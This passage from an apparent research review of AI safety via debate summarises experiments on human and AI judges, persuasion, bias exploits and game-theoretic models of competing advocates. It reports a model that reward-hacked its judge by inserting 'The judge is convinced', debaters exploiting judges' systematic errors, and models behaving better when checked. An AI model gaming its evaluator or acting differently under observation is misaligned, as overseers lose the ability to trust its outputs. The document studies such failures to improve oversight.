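Competition seems to have helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 22.9% of sessions with a lone consultant, compared with 8.6% of debates. It is less clear that debate was better at correcting wrong beliefs. Among judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, though this difference could also be due to chance.

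In 2026, Carro and colleagues ran a similar test on little-known scientific and technical developments, such as laboratory-grown embryo models. They chose judges so that about half started with a false general belief, for instance that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of at most 100 words per debater. Each person judged one session. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy.

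The table gives the accuracy of human judges in these experiments.

| Study | What the judges lacked | Who argued | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The text | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | The text | Language models | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | The text | Language models | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Expert knowledge of COVID-19 | Language models | 70% | 60% |
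| Carro and colleagues | Expert knowledge of new technology | Language models | 58% | 49% |

In the last row, Carro and colleagues' debate group began well below the other groups, which all started near 50%, so part of its improvement may be recovery from an unlucky start. Judging from the percentages, the debate group also had only about 90 judges and the consultancy group about 80, too few to rule out chance as the reason for a nine-point difference in final accuracy.

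Some of the gains may come from the judges rather than the method. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed. They concluded that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

The clearest example of competition making an error worse comes from AI judges with false beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. After reading a debate, the copies with the true belief improved from 91% to 93%, while those with the false belief fell from 13% to 8%. Both groups read the same arguments, and each moved further in the direction it already favoured. A lone consultant had the opposite effect, lowering the first group to 75% and raising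 the second from 11% to 21%.

The result isn't general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro with a false belief improved from 4% to 20% after debate. The instructions told the models to argue from the belief, but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the instruction to argue from it.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

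In these experiments with human judges, the consultant defended the wrong answer about half the time. This even split simplifies the comparison with debate, which always has one advocate on each side. But a reasonably accurate AI adviser would presumably defend the wrong answer less often, and Elasky and colleagues point out that the even split can make consultancy look artificially weak.

Rahman and colleagues' results depend heavily on whether the judge started out right or wrong. The table combines their figures for the two groups.

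| What the judge heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant defending the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| A debate | 63% | 70% |

A consultant arguing alone moved the judges by almost the same amount whether he was right or wrong. Judges who heard an honest consultant were more accurate than judges who heard a debate. If judges had trusted every consultant equally, one who was right more than about 70% of the time would have left them more accurate, on average, than debate did. With a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would have been right about 79% of the time.

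Someone choosing a helpful adviser might therefore prefer the consultant, but a developer uses debate to catch the cases where the model is wrong. When the model was wrong, the judges were right 37% of the time with a consultant and 70% with a debate. An average over ordinary questions hides this difference. Anyone relying on that average also assumes that the model's errors are honest mistakes, but a model rewarded for convincing the judge may learn to make wrong answers look right.

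Forced lying can also make consultancy look too good. The models in Michael and colleagues' experiment were poor liars, and judges were more accurate with them than with human consultants. A developer who relied on that 80% accuracy would be relying on the model being bad at lying, which training can change.

One way to make the comparison fairer is to let the consultant choose its own answer. Elasky and colleagues did this, and debate still helped in the three pairs. The other is to let the judge hear a separate consultant for each answer. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, this alone produced most of debate's advantage.

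### Persuasive advocates

So far, in experiments with hidden texts, judges have become more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, despite the risk that persuasive debaters would mislead them. Khan and colleagues found this gain, and an experiment with self-play training found a similar one for debate but not for consultancy. In both experiments, quoting the hidden text was one of the best ways to persuade the judge, and the text favoured the right answer.

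Engels and colleagues found that an AI judge did better in debates as its general ability increased. More capable debaters were no better at fooling the judge, which the researchers expected because debaters on both sides became stronger together.

When an advocate has no opponent, their persuasiveness depends little on whether their claims are true. In the preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for British policy positions in written conversations. The people included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They raised their listeners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

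Speed and volume seem to explain the difference. The AI systems wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with how much listeners changed their views.

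Accuracy mattered much less. The share of an advocate's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether listeners thought he had lied or made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

None of these listeners heard the other side, so the experiment resembles consultancy. If two equally capable AI debaters could each move a judge 13 points towards their own answer, together they would leave him where he started, whichever of them was right. The rival would have prevented a one-sided push without bringing the judge closer to the truth. Debate improves his accuracy only if the honest debater moves him further than the dishonest one, say by 13 points against 9. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment can't show whether this happens, because policy positions don't have right answers the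 way factual questions do.

The result on accuracy still matters for debate. If a judge can't tell that Alice invented a statistic, he may not believe Bob's accusation unless Bob can show him the table with the real figure.

The judge may also respond to style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, wrote debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use a technique that exploits a common bias: logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon, extra length, or a strong emphasis on early information. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

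Each technique appeared equally often on the honest and dishonest sides. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, so a side won about 17 points more often when it used one than when its opponent did. The four techniques had effects of similar size, but there was too little data to establish the effect of any single one.

The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these techniques, but it is a weak test of whether competition corrects the resulting errors. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out a false choice or told the judge to ignore the jargon. Such a warning might have helped, since judges who correctly identified the side using a technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But only 30% of judges identified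 it, and those judges may have been more careful readers anyway. Liu and colleagues also kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six language models and pushed none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

Judges in the study were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order could explain the difference, but the honest side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke first may just have been easier to solve.

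Models can find such weaknesses in a judge without being told to look for them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained without a critic learned to add remarks such as "The judge is convinced" to its solutions. An opponent could counter these remarks by telling the judge to disregard them, but this would work only if the judge did so.

### The judge as an oracle

Formal debate protocols treat the judge in a way that hides most of these problems. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes the usual model. A person is an oracle, which in complexity theory means a source of answers that a program can consult but not inspect. If X is the set of possible questions and Y the set of answers, the human oracle is a function

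H: X → ΔY,

where ΔY means the probability distributions over Y, since people's answers vary.

The full argument for an answer is a long calculation, M, that relies on human judgements, H, at some steps, and its result is M(H). A theorem about a debate protocol guarantees only that the debate reaches M(H), not that M(H) is true.

Random errors in people's judgements do little harm when many people vote. If each person independently has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, the majority of 101 people will be right about 98% of the time. But if something about the question gives each person a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. These errors are systematic, and asking more people makes the wrong answer look more certain.

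Recursive debate can lead straight to such an error. In the budget example, Bob steered the debate to line 8, where Alice had claimed 230 instead of 130. Suppose a smudge makes everybody read the 130 as 230. The judge then sees 230 on line 8, and Alice wins. She needs only one smudged line, because she decides where to put the false amount. If people misread 1% of the lines in a million-line budget, she has 10,000 to choose from.

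According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this kind of exploitation judge hacking and argue that it could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a related argument about AI systems that do research. Training them against human reviewers removes the mistakes the reviewers catch, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to notice them.

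### Letting Bob overrule the oracle

Irving's proposal starts from a weaker assumption about people. They may be systematically wrong on some questions, and nobody knows which, but these make up at most a fraction ε of all questions drawn from some distribution μ:

P(H is wrong about x) ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

Bob may then reject the oracle's answers on up to the same fraction ε of questions and replace them with whatever he likes. If Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument for her claim would still hold despite any errors on up to that fraction of questions.

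Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a statistical method, and Bob may reject 10% of the judgements about them, which is nine papers. If people judge that 66 papers support the method, Bob can reduce the count to 57, which is still a majority, so Alice wins. If they judge that 55 do, he can reduce it to 46, and she loses. As with the stability rules, a narrow result fails even if it is right.

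Bob has to decide which answers he distrusts before the debate begins, because otherwise he could reject any answer that hurt his case. A complete list would be far too long to write. Irving therefore uses a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, as in cross-examination. The developer asks Cliff about each question as it comes up and resets Cliff every time. To make sure that Cliff doesn't reject too many answers, the developer also tests it on a sample of questions from μ. One difficulty is that Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance to know which answers to reject.

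The choice of μ is harder. Suppose people are wrong about only 1% of ordinary questions. Trained debaters might steer towards strange questions, nearly all of which fall within that 1%. If Bob could reject people's judgements on only 1% of the questions that arise in debates, he would have to accept almost all of these errors. If he could instead reject their judgements on 1% of ordinary questions, he could reject 10,000 out of a million, including every judgement about the 99 papers, and Alice could never win by telling the truth.

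Wei Dai, a commenter, raised a similar objection, using the problem of deciding whether a computer program will ever stop. The answers relevant to any one program are a tiny share of all possible answers, so Bob could reject every one of them. Wei Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε by experiment when the questions that matter often have no answer key. One reply was that a team of experts with more time could recheck a sample of answers, which would help if μ were known. Another suggestion was to raise ε until debates stop producing useful results and then lower it slightly. That would find the most caution a developer could use while still getting useful results, but it might not be enough.

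A less ambitious version of the idea would only warn the judge. In the discussion of UK AISI's research agenda, a member of the team described a protocol that checks whether errors in some small fraction of the human answers could reverse the result. If they could, the protocol would report the result as uncertain instead of naming a winner. The judge would lose some correct verdicts but would know which results not to rely on.

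### More than one judge

Developers can also try to improve the human answers in the first place. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* asks whether it helps to combine several people's judgements, give more weight to confident ones, or let the judges discuss the case. Carro and colleagues tested all three with groups of human judges. After reading debates, groups that voted improved from 43% to 63% accuracy, and groups that weighted votes by confidence improved from 46% to 65%. Discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63% before it and 62% after.

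A single judge's confidence also helped indicate whether the verdict was right. People were right 61% of the time overall after reading a debate, but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A developer could use only the confident verdicts as rewards, though this would mean discarding many verdicts. The approach would fail if debaters learned to make judges confident in wrong answers. The experiment didn't test this because it involved no training.

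Extra judges help less when they make the same mistakes. Voting by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 brought no significant gain, and requiring the copies to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%. When they didn't have to agree, a copy that was alone in holding the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a copy that was alone in holding the wrong answer. But discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% for panels of seven judges drawn from several models. Those judges also had different assigned personalities, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or the mix of personalities made the difference.

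## Competition among advocates who commit in advance

In a disclosure game, the advocates already know the facts when they decide what to show the judge. Economists also model competing advocates who choose how they will inform the judge before anyone knows the facts, and who can't change that choice afterwards. A company that promises to publish the result of a drug trial, whatever it is, is in roughly this position. So is a company that releases an AI model, because the weights fix how the model will answer questions that nobody has asked yet.

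### Choosing the tests first

In Gentzkow and Kamenica's version, several advocates share the judge's initial beliefs and have no private information. They choose tests simultaneously and at no cost. Everyone sees the chosen tests and their results, and the judge updates his beliefs correctly. An advocate may choose a slanted test or none, but can't hide or alter a result.

Suppose a town council thinks there is a 30% chance that a bus is safe, and will buy it if that chance rises to at least 50%. The dealer wants the sale, and the garage that services the old bus wants to stop it. The dealer can order a lenient test that passes every safe bus and three in seven unsafe ones. Out of 100 such buses, 30 safe ones and 30 unsafe ones pass. The council knows how lenient the test is, so a pass raises its estimate to exactly 50%, and it buys the bus.

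| Tests ordered | Council buys | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 30% |
| The dealer's lenient test | 60% | 30% |
| The lenient test, then a perfect test of every bus that passes | 30% | 0% |

The lenient test doubles the dealer's sales compared with a perfect one and leaves the council wrong as often as no test would. But the garage gains by ordering the perfect test as a follow-up, which cuts sales from 60% to 30%. If nobody had ordered a test, the dealer would have gained by ordering the perfect one, which would have raised sales from zero to 30%.

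By the same reasoning, every equilibrium in which neither side chooses its tests at random leaves the council certain. If some combination of results left the council 80% confident, it would buy, and the garage would gain from running a perfect test in those cases because one sale in five would then fall through. If the council were only 20% confident, it would not buy, and the dealer would gain from the same test.

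Ravindran and Cui proved a general result of this kind in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*. As *Emergent Alignment via Competition* summarizes it, advocates with completely opposed interests reveal the state in every equilibrium if their payoffs are "globally nonlinear". With two states, this means that a graph of the dealer's payoff against the council's confidence is not a straight line. The example meets this condition because the payoff jumps from 0 to 1 at 50% confidence.

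Suppose instead that the price rises in a straight line with the council's confidence, at £1,000 per percentage point, so that a bus known to be safe sells for £100,000 and one known to be unsafe for nothing. Correctly updated beliefs average out at their starting value, here 30%, so the dealer can expect £30,000 whatever tests anyone orders. Since neither side gains from a test, ordering none is an equilibrium. The council then always pays £30,000, which is the wrong price whether or not the bus is safe.

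The 1986 theorem about verifiable claims would have settled this case. A dealer who already knows that his bus is safe gains by proving it. If he must choose the test before he knows, he expects to lose as much from bad results as he gains from good ones. Similarly, if a debate rewarded each side according to the probability the judge stated for it, neither debater would have an incentive to prefer one policy over another, provided the judge knew both debaters' policies and updated correctly.

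The nonlinearity condition can hold only if every state calls for a different decision. It fails if ten faults would all lead the council to reject the bus, because neither side then gains from showing which fault the bus has. This does not harm the council, because the follow-up argument still leaves the council certain whether to buy.

### When rivalry can't reduce information

Most rivals aren't completely opposed. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that competition between them is at least harmless if each advocate, whatever the others have chosen, can add a test that takes the judge to any better-informed position the advocates could reach together. An equilibrium then can't be less informative than the outcome the advocates would choose if they colluded. If it were, at least one of them would prefer the collusive outcome and could bring it about alone.

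This condition fails for their two drug companies because each can test only its own drug. The companies tell consumers less when they compete than when they work together. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given consumer. Half of consumers always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only a drug that is more than 50% likely to work well. The table gives the two companies' market shares, with company 1 first.

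| | Company 2 doesn't test | Company 2 tests its drug |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 doesn't test** | 25%, 25% | 40%, 20% |
| **Company 1 tests its drug** | 20%, 40% | 34%, 34% |

A company loses customers by testing its own drug, whatever its rival does. Neither company therefore tests, although both would do better if both tested. If each company could test the other's drug, each would want to, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

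Teja, Ghalme and Gujar (2026), in *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information*, study sellers who each see only their own product. Suppose two dealers each have a bus with an independent 30% chance of being safe, and the council buys the more promising one if it is at least 50% confident in it. If both dealers use perfect tests, each sells 25.5% of the time. If one switches to the lenient test, he sells 42% of the time, because his bus passes 60% of the time and his rival's fails 70% of the time. So honesty isn't an equilibrium. Teja and colleagues show that the buyer can make honesty an equilibrium, whatever the initial probabilities, by also committing in advance to a rule, possibly randomized, for acting on what she learns.

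Even where Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition holds, it guarantees only that competing advocates reveal at least as much as colluding ones would. If both advocates want the judge to stay ignorant, colluding advocates would reveal nothing, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the judge learns anything. It also requires the advocates to choose simultaneously. When they take turns, as debaters do, an advocate may withhold something helpful because revealing it would provoke a damaging reply. The model also assumes that nobody can hide a result among useless messages, which the long critiques in debate training came close to doing.

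### What a released model commits to

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* treats the release of an AI model as a commitment of this kind. The provider fixes the weights, which determine how likely the model is to give each possible reply in any conversation. Unlike a salesman, who can change his pitch when he sees the customer, the provider has to choose before the conversation starts.

Commitment makes the ban on forgery unnecessary. The council can learn from a pass on the lenient test only because it knows how many unsafe buses pass. Similarly, a user who knew a model's policy could interpret its answers without the model having to prove anything.

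In practice, nobody can determine a model's policy from its weights. According to the paper, users learn the policy indirectly, from knowing which product they are using and how it has answered them and others before. This works better for common behaviour than for rare. If a model misleads its user in one conversation in 1,000, a person who checks 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of finding no example. The person also needs to know the right answers to recognize a misleading one, and a model that can detect when someone is checking may behave better during the check.

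Providers also replace their models, so a record built with one version may not apply to the next. The researchers add that as AI agents carry more memory between sessions, economic models without commitment, such as cheap talk, may describe them better. The guarantees in this section would then no longer apply.

### Interests that average out

The dealer and the garage care only about the sale, but *Emergent Alignment via Competition* considers providers who may share some of the user's goals. Suppose several drug companies each sponsor a model that advises doctors. Each model favours effective treatment but also its sponsor's drugs. No single model is a good adviser, but if every relevant company has one, averaging the models' preferences cancels out the biases towards particular drugs and leaves the doctor's own goal.

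To state this exactly, let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i, all between 0 and 1. The condition is that some weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and some constant c satisfy

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The number ε measures how far the user's interests lie from the nearest weighted mixture of the providers' interests.

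The paper's courtroom example shows why this helps. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. The prosecutor gets 2 if a guilty defendant is convicted, 1 if an innocent one is convicted, and 0 for an acquittal. The defence lawyer gets 2 if an innocent defendant is acquitted, 1 if a guilty one is acquitted, and 0 for a conviction. The judge gets 2 for a right verdict and 1 for a wrong one, so the judge's payoff always equals the sum of the two lawyers' payoffs. The table gives the average payoffs.

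| What the judge learns | Prosecutor | Defence | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so he always convicts | 5/3 | 0 | 5/3 |
| Only the result of a test slanted to suit the defence | 2/3 | 1 | 5/3 |
| Whether the defendant is guilty | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 |

The slanted test clears every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. If the advocates ignore each other, the defence lawyer's best choice is this test and the prosecutor's is to reveal nothing. So the mixture condition alone doesn't protect a judge whose advocates ignore each other. Once they take each other into account, the prosecutor sees that he could double his payoff by revealing the truth.

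Either lawyer can reveal everything alone. In equilibrium, therefore, the prosecutor must get at least 4/3 and the defence at least 2/3, because otherwise one of them would reveal everything. The judge's payoff is the sum of theirs, so he must get at least 2, which is the most he can get.

The general theorem uses the same argument. Suppose a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best. Any provider could release that model, and the user would act the same way whichever provider released it. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so each provider's equilibrium payoff is at least as high as its payoff under the aligned model. The same is therefore true of the weighted mixture of their payoffs. Since this mixture is within ε of the user's payoff in both outcomes, she loses at most 2ε compared with having the aligned model. This holds in every equilibrium between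 the providers.

The theorem guarantees nothing in the case of the dealer and the garage. However the council weights the desire to sell and the desire to prevent the sale, the mixture doesn't depend on whether the bus is safe. If a right decision is worth 1 to the council and a wrong one 0, the closest mixture is off by 1/2, and the theorem allows a loss of 2 × 1/2 = 1, the most the council could lose. The theorem also guarantees nothing for two debaters who care only about winning. The relevant result for them is Ravindran and Cui's.

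The condition can hold if many providers try to serve the user's interests and their errors are independent. With 10 possible actions and 100 states, the paper's bound guarantees an ε of 0.1 with 95% probability with at least 530 models. But errors that the models share don't average out. If every drug company prefers selling some drug to selling none, so does every mixture of their preferences, and a patient who needs no drug is badly served. Bergemann and colleagues' coupled rewards also make biases cancel, but they rely on the human to design the rewards, which nobody does here.

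### What the user has to work out

The user doesn't need to know the weights in the mixture. But the theorem assumes that she knows every model's policy and how likely each state is, questions the models optimally, and draws the correct conclusion from their answers. The researchers acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic and prove two variants of the theorem.

In one variant, she tells the models in each round how good each action currently looks to her, and at the end she chooses at random, with better-looking actions more likely. An aligned model then only needs to teach her roughly how good each action is. That is possible if her information and the models' information overlap, so that each is less useful to her once she has the other. But the bound requires about 120 trillion rounds of conversation to estimate the values of two actions to within 0.1 with 95% reliability. Real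 conversations might need far fewer, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

In the other variant, she tries all the models during an evaluation period and then uses only the best one. She again loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model, even if that model couldn't have taught her the best action. If she lost more, any provider could win her over by releasing the aligned model, and at least one provider would prefer that result.

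This is closer to how people choose software, but she has to find out how well her decisions turned out with each model. A doctor can do this by seeing whether patients recover, but people want debate for questions that have no known answers to check against.

The providers also face a hard calculation. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) cites a proof that computing even one advocate's best response is NP-hard in a closely related model, so no known method is fast in every case. Real providers may therefore never reach the equilibria the theorems describe.

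### Tests of the mixture condition

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* first tests whether mixtures of models come closer to a user than single models do. GPT-4.1 mini rated 1,000 ethical scenarios, with one prompt standing in for the user and 100 rewordings of it standing in for models whose preferences differed slightly from hers. The best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single rewording. In a similar test on film ratings, with real viewers' average ratings as the target, the reduction was about 71%. The weights matter, because a plain average of the 100 film raters did worse than the best one alone.

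They also used answers to American opinion surveys, with individual people as users and nine language models as providers, and mixtures again fitted better than any single model. The mixtures reduced average error, but the theorem requires the mixture to be close for every action in every state. A rating shows what a model answers when asked, which may differ from the outcome its provider would steer users towards.

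A second set of experiments computed equilibria of the game in which the user picks one model. The payoff tables had a few states and actions and up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and sometimes only that well. Adding a second provider usually helped her considerably. The players were optimization routines working from known payoffs, so the results show that the bound can be tight, but they don't show how language models or companies would compete.

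### One provider, or many users

Without competition, a user may gain little from a misaligned model even if she knows its policy. Yachbes and Tardos study a user who guesses a list of yes-or-no facts, and a single AI that wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible. She can't do worse than she would alone, because she can ignore the AI. But when the AI chooses the policy that suits it best, she closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. If she would get 6 facts out of 10 right by herself, she can expect at most 8. If the facts are independent of one another, she gains nothing, just as the council gained nothing from the lenient test. The largest gain in their examples is about 26%, with six related facts.

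Having many users creates a different difficulty, because one model may have to serve people whom its provider wants to treat differently. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the version in which each user picks one model. If providers can offer each user a separate policy, the earlier argument applies to each user separately, provided that each provider's payoff splits into a separate part for each user and that each user's interests lie close to a mixture of the parts that concern her. The guarantee also holds when new users arrive, whatever their preferences. But it covers only information that all the relevant providers have, and each user has to work out how a policy aimed at her alone behaves, so she may learn little from other people's experience with the product.

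If each provider must offer everyone the same policy, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose there are two providers and two users. Each provider gains 1/3 if one user learns the truth and 2/3 if the other stays uninformed, but the providers disagree about which user should learn the truth. Revealing it to both users would gain a provider 1/3 and lose it 2/3, so both providers reveal nothing. Collina and colleagues show that users may then get a payoff as low as 0.01, when an aligned model would have given them 1.

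A stronger condition fixes this when providers can reveal everything they know. Each provider's payoff must be close to a weighted mixture of the users' payoffs, and every user must have some weight in at least one provider's mixture. A user then loses at most 2ε/λ, where λ is the largest weight any provider gives her. In the researchers' survey data, with political groups as users, 1/λ for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and over 10,000 with the worst. Even at 7, an ε of 0.08 would allow a loss of more than 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. Adding one or two more models reduced 1/λ by orders of magnitude. Adding a user can also break the guarantee. In one example, the first user's payoff falls from 1 to 2/3 when a second user joins whom the provider wants to keep uninformed.

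### The same five conditions

The table sets the mixture theorem beside the five conditions for disclosure games.

| Condition for verifiable claims | With commitment in advance |
|---|---|
| Claims cannot be false | Dropped. The user relies on knowing each model's fixed policy |
| A complete proof exists, and the judge can take it in | Weakened. Some conversation must be able to teach the user her best action, and if she picks a single model, even that isn't needed |
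| The advocate whom the mistake hurts has the proof | Strengthened. Every provider with weight in the mixture must be able to release the aligned model |
| For every wrong decision, some advocate prefers the right one | Strengthened. The user's interests must lie close to a mixture of the providers' interests |
| The judge decides correctly on proven facts | Strengthened. The user must also draw correct conclusions from what each policy would have produced in other states |

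An exact mixture implies the fourth condition. If a decision is worse for the user, the mixture of the providers' payoffs is also lower, so at least one provider must prefer the right decision. The fourth condition doesn't imply an exact mixture, since the dealer and the garage always disagree about a wrong decision, but no mixture of their payoffs matches the council's interests. Commitment requires more than the fourth condition because a provider chooses one policy for all states and may accept a loss in one state for a gain in another.

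The main attraction of the 1986 result was that the judge could be naive, and the change to the fifth condition removes this advantage. The mixture theorem gives no guarantee for a user who misjudges the value of a model's answers.
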